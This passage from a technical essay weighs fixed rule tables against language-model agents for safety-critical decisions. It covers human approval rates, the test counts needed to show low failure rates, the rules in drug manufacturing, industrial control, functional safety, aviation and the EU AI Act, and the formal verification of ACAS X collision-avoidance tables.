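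People can cover some of the gap if the system passes unclear cases to them. Progent offers evidence that this can work with few interruptions. When its model proposes a new policy, a solver checks whether it would allow anything the old one did not. The system applies restrictions automatically but asks for approval before it grants new permissions. Only 6% of the changes needed approval. In their main tests, Shi and colleagues approved all of these automatically, as a careless user might. When a person reviewed them, along with the initial policy, no attack succeeded.

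The share of cases that need a person can be much higher. In the study by Pacella and colleagues, policy required approval for 43 of 166 profiles (26%), and Llama 3.1 would have also required it for some profiles that didn't need it.

Suppose the shipping company receives 10,000 orders a month and the engine flags 500 of them for an employee to review. At ten minutes each, the reviews take 83 hours, or about half a full-time job. If 20 of the 10,000 orders are dangerous and the engine flags 18 of those, more than 96% of the flagged orders are harmless. Like people who review many rule changes, the employee may stop reading closely. If the employee overlooks one in ten of the dangerous orders flagged, the company stops about 16 of the 20.

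The employee never sees the two orders that the engine didn't flag. The container in Ningbo was a similar case, because the program didn't classify anything about the order as unclear. The company could also have an employee check a random sample of routine orders, but a 1% sample would have only a 1% chance of including any particular dangerous order.

### Matching the arrangement to the decision

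Where to place a check depends largely on when a mistake starts to matter. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) argue in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* that a model's output may vary freely while it is a draft. The company then needs a check only when later steps begin to rely on the result. Two runs can produce different route plans without harm if a program checks the chosen plan before the agent books anything. If an action can't be undone, the check has to come before it.

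Most decisions have several of the features in the table. When those features suit different arrangements, the company can combine the arrangements, for example by getting the port from a lookup table and still sending the booking through a gatekeeper.

| Feature of the decision | Arrangement it favours | Shipping example |
|---|---|---|
| Few inputs with fixed values, and the same answer for months | Rules first | Choosing a port from three condition codes |
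| Known correct answer for every case | Code written in advance and tested on past cases | Calculating a port fee from the published tariff |
| Free text or too many combinations to list, but clear limits | Gatekeeper | Arranging a route by email, with unlicensed ports blocked |
| Right answer changes often | Gatekeeper, with rules only for the limits that stay the same | Finding a free berth during a strike |
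| Mistake is cheap to reverse | Rules first, with the model handling the rest | Reserving a berth that the company can cancel free of charge |
| Mistake can't be reversed | Gatekeeper before the action, with unclear cases passed to a person | Loading hazardous cargo |
| No single correct answer, but some requirements a program can check | Veto | Accepting a damage report |

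## What safety-critical sectors require

A shipping company can choose most of these arrangements for itself, but laws and technical standards narrow the choice in a drug factory, a waterworks or an aircraft. Most of these rules mainly require things other than determinism, although PRECEPT suggests otherwise when it calls stochastic decisions unsuitable for safety-critical applications.

| | Same output for the same input | Traceable decisions | Human oversight | Limit on failures |
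|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines manufacturing (draft) | Required of trained models in critical uses | Testers record what influenced the model | Qualified staff answer for generative AI in non-critical uses | No worse than the process it replaces |
| Industrial control (voluntary guidance) | No | Logs of inputs and outputs | A person in the loop for active control | Thresholds set by the operator |
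| Functional safety | No general requirement | From safety requirement to test | Depends on the system | Numerical limits for four levels |
| Aviation | Required of flight-critical software | From requirement to code and test | Depends on the system | One catastrophic failure per billion flight hours |
| EU AI Act | No | Automatic logs | Required of high-risk systems | "Appropriate" accuracy, without a number |

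### Medicines manufacturing

Drug makers in the European Union must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), and a planned annex to the GMP guidelines would cover artificial intelligence. The European Commission and PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, issued the consultation draft of *Annex 22* in July 2025. It applies to trained models in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Such a model must be static, so it can't adapt while in use, and must give identical outputs for identical inputs. Under the draft, large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications".

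The draft derives this exclusion from the condition on outputs. A model running on the deterministic inference systems described earlier would meet that condition, because it returns the same answer to the same prompt. The draft would still exclude it by name.

A model must meet other requirements besides being deterministic. An expert in the manufacturing process must approve a description of the model's intended use and its acceptance criteria, which must require performance at least as good as that of the process it replaces. The test data must cover rare cases and stay separate from the training data. During testing, the system must record which input features contributed to each decision. After approval, any change to the model or the process requires an assessment of whether to retest the model.

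A table of rules may not fall under the draft annex, which covers only models that learned their function from data. A table written by a pharmacist is ordinary software under Annex 11, which was last substantively updated in 2011, according to European Pharmaceutical Review. A PRECEPT agent learns the table's rows by trying options, so an inspector could reasonably treat the table as a trained model. Because the agent also rewrites the table during use, the table would then count as a dynamic model, which the draft excludes from critical uses. A company could avoid this exclusion by freezing the table and releasing each new version only after testing.

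A frozen table with exact lookup meets the condition on outputs, and an inspector can easily see which conditions led to a decision. But that does not show that the rows are right or that the key contains everything that matters. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* describes a tool that rated the risk of departures from procedure at several sites. At a packaging site, its ratings were always medium or low because the model had learned from a sterile manufacturing site, where words such as "sterile" pointed to a serious problem. Quality staff approved every rating because each looked plausible, and the error became visible only when somebody compared several months of results by site.

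Running that tool twice on the same report would not have exposed the error. A rule store would have exposed it only if its key included a site code, because then no row would have matched.

The annex is still a draft. In February, the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) reported about 1,300 comments and expected to publish the final text by the end of the year. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) from a June meeting give early 2027 as the new expected date.

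The revision may drop the exclusion of language models. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, a page about an expert workshop in summer 2026, the consultation suggested support for potentially allowing generative AI. The agency asked the experts how reliably guardrails can prevent or contain made-up data, and whether some critical decisions should remain off limits to generative AI regardless of safeguards. Cuddy, the agency's representative, told Cell & Gene (2026) that one possible change is to judge a model by its impact on the product instead of by whether it is deterministic or probabilistic. A rule store would then lose its formal advantage over a language model, though it would still be much easier to test.

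### Industrial control

Operational technology consists of the computers that control physical processes, such as the gates of a dam or the dosing of chemicals in drinking water. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies published voluntary guidance on using AI in these systems, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

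The agencies give this advice because AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions on its own and can invent plausible but false information. They mention elsewhere that engineers usually build randomness into language models, but they don't base their advice on it. A model that invented the same pressure reading on every run would be just as unsuitable.

They recommend logging the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity clearly distinct from any human user's. Operators should limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. They should also define safe operating limits and be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Before adopting AI, they should check whether an established technology would be enough.

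Fixed rules are such a technology. The guidance mentions ladder logic, the rule-like programs that run in many industrial controllers, and safety instrumented systems, which bring a plant to a safe state when a measurement leaves its permitted range. A lookup table that closes a valve whenever a sensor reports "pressure high" and "pump running" would be familiar to a plant engineer, who could test it the same way as those systems.

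If a combination of sensor readings has no row, a PRECEPT agent may fall back on the language model, which then makes the kind of decision that the agencies advise against. The operator would have to replace that fallback with a fixed safe action, such as closing the valve and alerting an employee. Exact lookup also can't detect a faulty sensor or guarantee that the answer arrives in time. A hash lookup is fast, but a parser that calls a model before every lookup may be too slow.

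### Functional safety

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, and many industries have their own versions of it. The standard defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown, each level limits the average probability that the function fails dangerously when needed. For one that works continuously, the limit applies to dangerous failures per hour.

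| Level | Dangerous failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 10⁻¹ | Below 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | Below 10⁻² | Below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | Below 10⁻³ | Below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | Below 10⁻⁴ | Below 10⁻⁸ |

Rabanser and colleagues give the limit for SIL 4 as 10⁻⁵, but that is the lower end of the range for this level.

The numbers apply mainly to hardware, which wears out and fails at random. Software faults are *systematic*, meaning the same circumstances always trigger the same failure. The standard therefore prescribes development and testing methods for software, with stricter ones at higher levels. Its 2010 edition recommends decision tables for specifying software and advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

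A wrong row in a rule store is a systematic fault because it fails every time its key is looked up. If one in every 500 emergencies uses that key, the row alone causes a dangerous failure in 0.2% of emergencies, which is too many for SIL 3. Replacing a model with a table makes the failure easier to find, but the failure rate may not fall until someone finds and corrects the row.

In 2024, ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI, TR 5469, which gives guidance rather than requirements. They have been working on a specification, TS 22440, to follow it. The report sorts AI technologies into three classes. Engineers can develop the first under existing safety standards, the second needs additional methods, and no known set of methods is sufficient for the third. A frozen table with structured inputs would probably belong to the first class, while a language model that decides freely when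 to shut down a reactor would be hard to place in any class but the third.

The report also considers AI outside the safety function. Suppose a plant needs its emergency shutdown once every ten years, and the shutdown fails 0.5% of the time it is needed. An accident then happens about once in 2,000 years. If an agent that optimises production raises the pressure so often that the plant needs the shutdown every year, an accident happens about once in 200 years, even though the safety system hasn't changed. A rule store can prevent this if its rows keep the agent away from high pressures, but engineers have to check the rows against the plant's physics.

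Exact lookup therefore fits the standard's preferred methods and makes it easy to link a requirement to a table row. Whether a system meets the numerical limit is still open, because that depends on the sensors, the hardware, the correctness of the rows and how often each key occurs.

### Aviation

The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, requires developers to link each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. The amount of evidence required depends on how severe the effects of a failure could be, from level E (no effect on safety) to level A (catastrophic). DO-178C sets no failure rate for software. Rabanser and colleagues cite a target from the US aviation authority of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but that target applies to the aircraft's systems as a whole. They also report that the authority requires flight-critical software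 to execute deterministically.

At DO-178C level A, the tests must show that every condition in the code can independently change the outcome of its decision. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, compared with 1,024 to try every combination. But a program that uses a lookup table contains hardly any decisions, so one test with a matching key and one without could cover most of its code while leaving nearly all the rows untested. DO-178C addresses this by treating such tables as *parameter data*, which developers must verify separately.

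Exact lookup therefore suits DO-178C well as long as the table stays fixed. An agent that learned a new row in flight would be using unverified data, so the airline would have to collect new rows on the ground and verify them before loading them.

Trained models fit the standard badly because no requirement corresponds to an individual weight in a neural network. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation in the US and Europe, has worked on this problem since 2019 and plans to publish a new standard, ARP6983/ED-324. A draft went out for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), and slides that month by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists ARP6983/ED-324 as under development, and the working group's page,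 EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives a target of 31 December 2026.

The same page describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" that other aircraft software lacks. This is misleading because many trained networks give the same output for the same input. Even these networks lack a link between requirements and weights.

ED-324 covers machine learning, so a table that engineers write from requirements would stay under DO-178C. A table that an agent learned from its own successes is harder to classify. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has proposed extending its AI guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which usually includes rule-based systems) and operations without a person present (EASA, 2026). The consultation closed in August 2026, and the proposal is not yet final.

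### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems in several fields at once. Articles 12 to 15 cover most of the properties discussed here.

| Article | Requirement | What exact lookup contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system automatically records relevant events | A rule identifier that is easy to log, if a program writes the log |
| 13 | Users can interpret the output and use it appropriately | A readable rule behind each decision |
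| 14 | People can oversee the system, override it and stop it | Little, because somebody has to build the controls and staff them |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are appropriate and consistent over the system's life | Consistency between runs, but not accuracy |

None of these articles requires identical outputs for identical inputs. A provider could use a language model whose outputs vary between runs if its accuracy is appropriate and stays at that level. Article 15 also requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later decisions. PRECEPT stores the first port that worked and never tries the others, which is a feedback loop of this general kind.

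The Act may not cover a table of rules written entirely by people, because its recitals exclude systems that only execute such rules. An agent that learns its own rules and uses a language model for the remaining cases would almost certainly count as AI. Whether it is high-risk depends on its use. The high-risk list includes critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity, but not booking sea freight.

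The articles don't apply to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, partly because the technical standards companies need to comply were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review reports that the December 2027 date covers critical infrastructure.

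The amendment also narrows the definition of "safety component", which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. A system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that adjusts a pump to save energy does not qualify just because the pump is part of a regulated machine, even though a bad adjustment could cause an accident. According to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the EU will put the high-risk requirements for machinery into the separate machinery regulation.

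### How much testing each design needs

In these sectors, determinism is useful more because it reduces the number of tests than because it meets a formal requirement. A table with ten conditions can have up to 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 keys. If the table is fixed, an expert can check each row once, which takes about 85 hours at five minutes per row. For the next version, the expert only has to check the rows that changed.

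With a stochastic agent, one correct answer proves little. Suppose a company wants to show that the agent fails less than once in 10,000 decisions. If the true failure rate were exactly *p* and the runs were independent, the probability of seeing no failure in *n* runs would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To reach 95% confidence, the company needs enough runs to push this below 5%:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 29,956.

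A convenient approximation is 3/*p*, or 30,000. If the agent fails once during the test, the company needs about 47,400 runs in total to support the same conclusion.

| What the company wants to show | Checks or failure-free runs |
|---|---|
| Every row in the table has the right action | 1,023 |
| The agent's average failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| Its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 for each key, with 95% confidence per key | About 30.6 million |
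| The same, with 95% confidence for all keys together | About 101.5 million |

The average failure rate is enough if all failures are equally serious and the test orders resemble the real ones, but it can hide a dangerous exception. Suppose explosives in a damaged container make up one order in 20,000, and the agent always gets these orders wrong but everything else right. The agent meets the requirement because its average failure rate is half the permitted limit. A company that finds this unacceptable needs a separate limit for that key.

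Testing every key separately takes many runs, but it is possible for decisions that a computer can simulate. At the 2.35 seconds that GPT-6 Astra typically took in the call-recording test, 30.6 million runs would take more than two years one after another, or about eight days with 100 running in parallel. To pass, the agent would also have to fail much less often than the limit allows. If its true failure rate were 1 in 100,000 for every key, about 265 of the 1,023 keys would still show at least one failure and need more runs. The company would have to repeat the tests after any update to the model.

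Deterministic inference reduces this only partly, because each new wording of a case still needs its own run.

Current evidence for LLM agents falls far short of these numbers. Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's whole task. They cite a benchmark with 2,000 test cases on which none of 16 popular agents scored above 60%. Newer agents may do much better, but even a perfect score on 2,000 cases would show only, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 1 in 670.

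No realistic amount of testing can show that software meets the strictest reliability requirements. Showing fewer than one failure per billion hours would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of operation. Butler and Finelli made this argument about life-critical software in 1993. It helps explain why aviation relies heavily on evidence about how developers wrote and checked the software. A lookup table suits this kind of evidence because a person or program can inspect the whole table.

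Checking the 1,023 rows doesn't test whether the agent forms the right key. If a parser reads free text, the company needs a sample of real orders for which people have determined the right keys. To show that fewer than one key in 10,000 is wrong, the parser again has to process about 30,000 orders without an error. At two minutes per order, preparing the sample takes about 1,000 hours, far longer than checking the table. If errors in ten fields are independent, the parser has to get each field right 99.999% of the time.

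This is still much less work than 30.6 million runs, and if the parser uses fixed rules, updating the language model doesn't invalidate the test. But the sample gives only an average, so a rare hazard may again need its own test. Where sensors or databases supply the conditions, engineers can check the conversion into codes directly and test the sensors with established methods.

### ACAS X, a lookup table for collision avoidance

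Aviation already has a safety-critical system that looks up its decisions in tables. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems, to succeed TCAS II. When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X gives the pilot an advisory such as "climb" or "do not climb". TCAS II, whose requirements Heimdahl and Leveson analysed, bases its advisories on rules written by engineers. For ACAS X, engineers described the problem and a computer calculated the tables.

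In the version for airliners, the description of a situation includes the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until they come too close horizontally and the advisory already in effect. The engineers divided these quantities into a grid of states. They also modeled how the aircraft might move next and assigned a penalty to each undesirable event. A collision has the largest penalty, but unnecessary alerts and sudden reversals also have one, since pilots may stop trusting a system that alerts them too often.

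A program then computed the expected cost *Q* of each advisory *a* in each state *s*:

*Q*(*s*,*a*) = *C*(*s*,*a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′|*s*,*a*) · min *Q*(*s*′,*a*′).

*C* is the immediate cost, *P* is the probability that state *s*′ comes next, the sum runs over all possible next states, and the minimum is over the advisories *a*′ available in *s*′. The method, *dynamic programming*, starts at the moment when the aircraft meet, where the outcome is known, and works backwards in time. This computation happens on the ground, long before the encounter.

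In flight, the system looks up the cost of each advisory and chooses the advisory with the lowest cost. Real measurements almost never fall exactly on a grid point, so the system interpolates between neighbouring points instead of using exact lookup. For example, if the aircraft are 440 feet apart vertically and the table has entries for 400 and 500 feet, the system interpolates between the costs in those two entries.

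| | At 400 feet | At 500 feet | Interpolated at 440 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| No advisory | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.26 |

With these invented costs, the system would advise the pilot to climb, but at 500 feet it would give no advisory. Because the sensors are imprecise, the system also averages the costs over several states the aircraft might be in, weighted by their probability. The same measurements still lead to the same advisory because the system uses the probabilities only as weights and draws no random numbers.

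Interpolation works because a small change in altitude usually changes the risk only slightly. A PRECEPT agent couldn't average Hamburg and Ningbo, and adding one code, HAZMAT, can change the right answer completely. Exact matching is safer for categories like these, but it gives no answer for a case without a row, whereas ACAS X can give one anywhere within its grid.

The tables were available before deployment, so researchers could search them for errors. Jeannin, Platzer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory did this in work published from 2015 on. They defined a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. For each advisory, they used a theorem prover to establish the positions from which a pilot who follows it will avoid a near mid-air collision. Their model treats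 movement as continuous, so the proof also covers positions between the grid points. Its assumptions include that the pilot responds within a certain time and with a certain acceleration.

They then compared these safe regions with the advisories from versions of ACAS X that were still under development, and found counterexamples in which a pilot could follow the advisory correctly and still have a near collision. For example, if another aircraft were flying level 80 feet above and the system advised "do not climb", a pilot who stayed level would be complying, but the two aircraft would pass within 100 feet of each other.

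A counterexample does not always mean that a real aircraft would be in danger, because the system can change its advisory as the encounter develops. The researchers therefore also analysed a weaker property, which accepts an advisory if a later one can still prevent the near collision. Some conflicts with a strict safety requirement are expected because the tables minimise average cost. An advisory with a tiny risk of collision can have a lower average cost than one that causes many unnecessary alerts.

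ACAS X therefore supports part of the case for rule lookup. Regulators can accept decisions from a table even in a highly demanding use, and researchers can examine that table exhaustively against a stated requirement. But the engineers had to model the danger, fix the tables before use and test them extensively in simulated encounters. PRECEPT's rows, by contrast, come from individual successes, and the agent can replace them at any time.

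ACAS Xu, a version for drones, had a table that needed more than two gigabytes of memory, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate it. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used a new verification program, Reluplex, to check whether the networks had certain properties, and proved many of them. One property required a network to advise either a weak left turn or no turn in a certain range of situations, but Reluplex found an input in that range for which the network advised something else. Because the network's weights were fixed, it would give the same advice every time it received that input.
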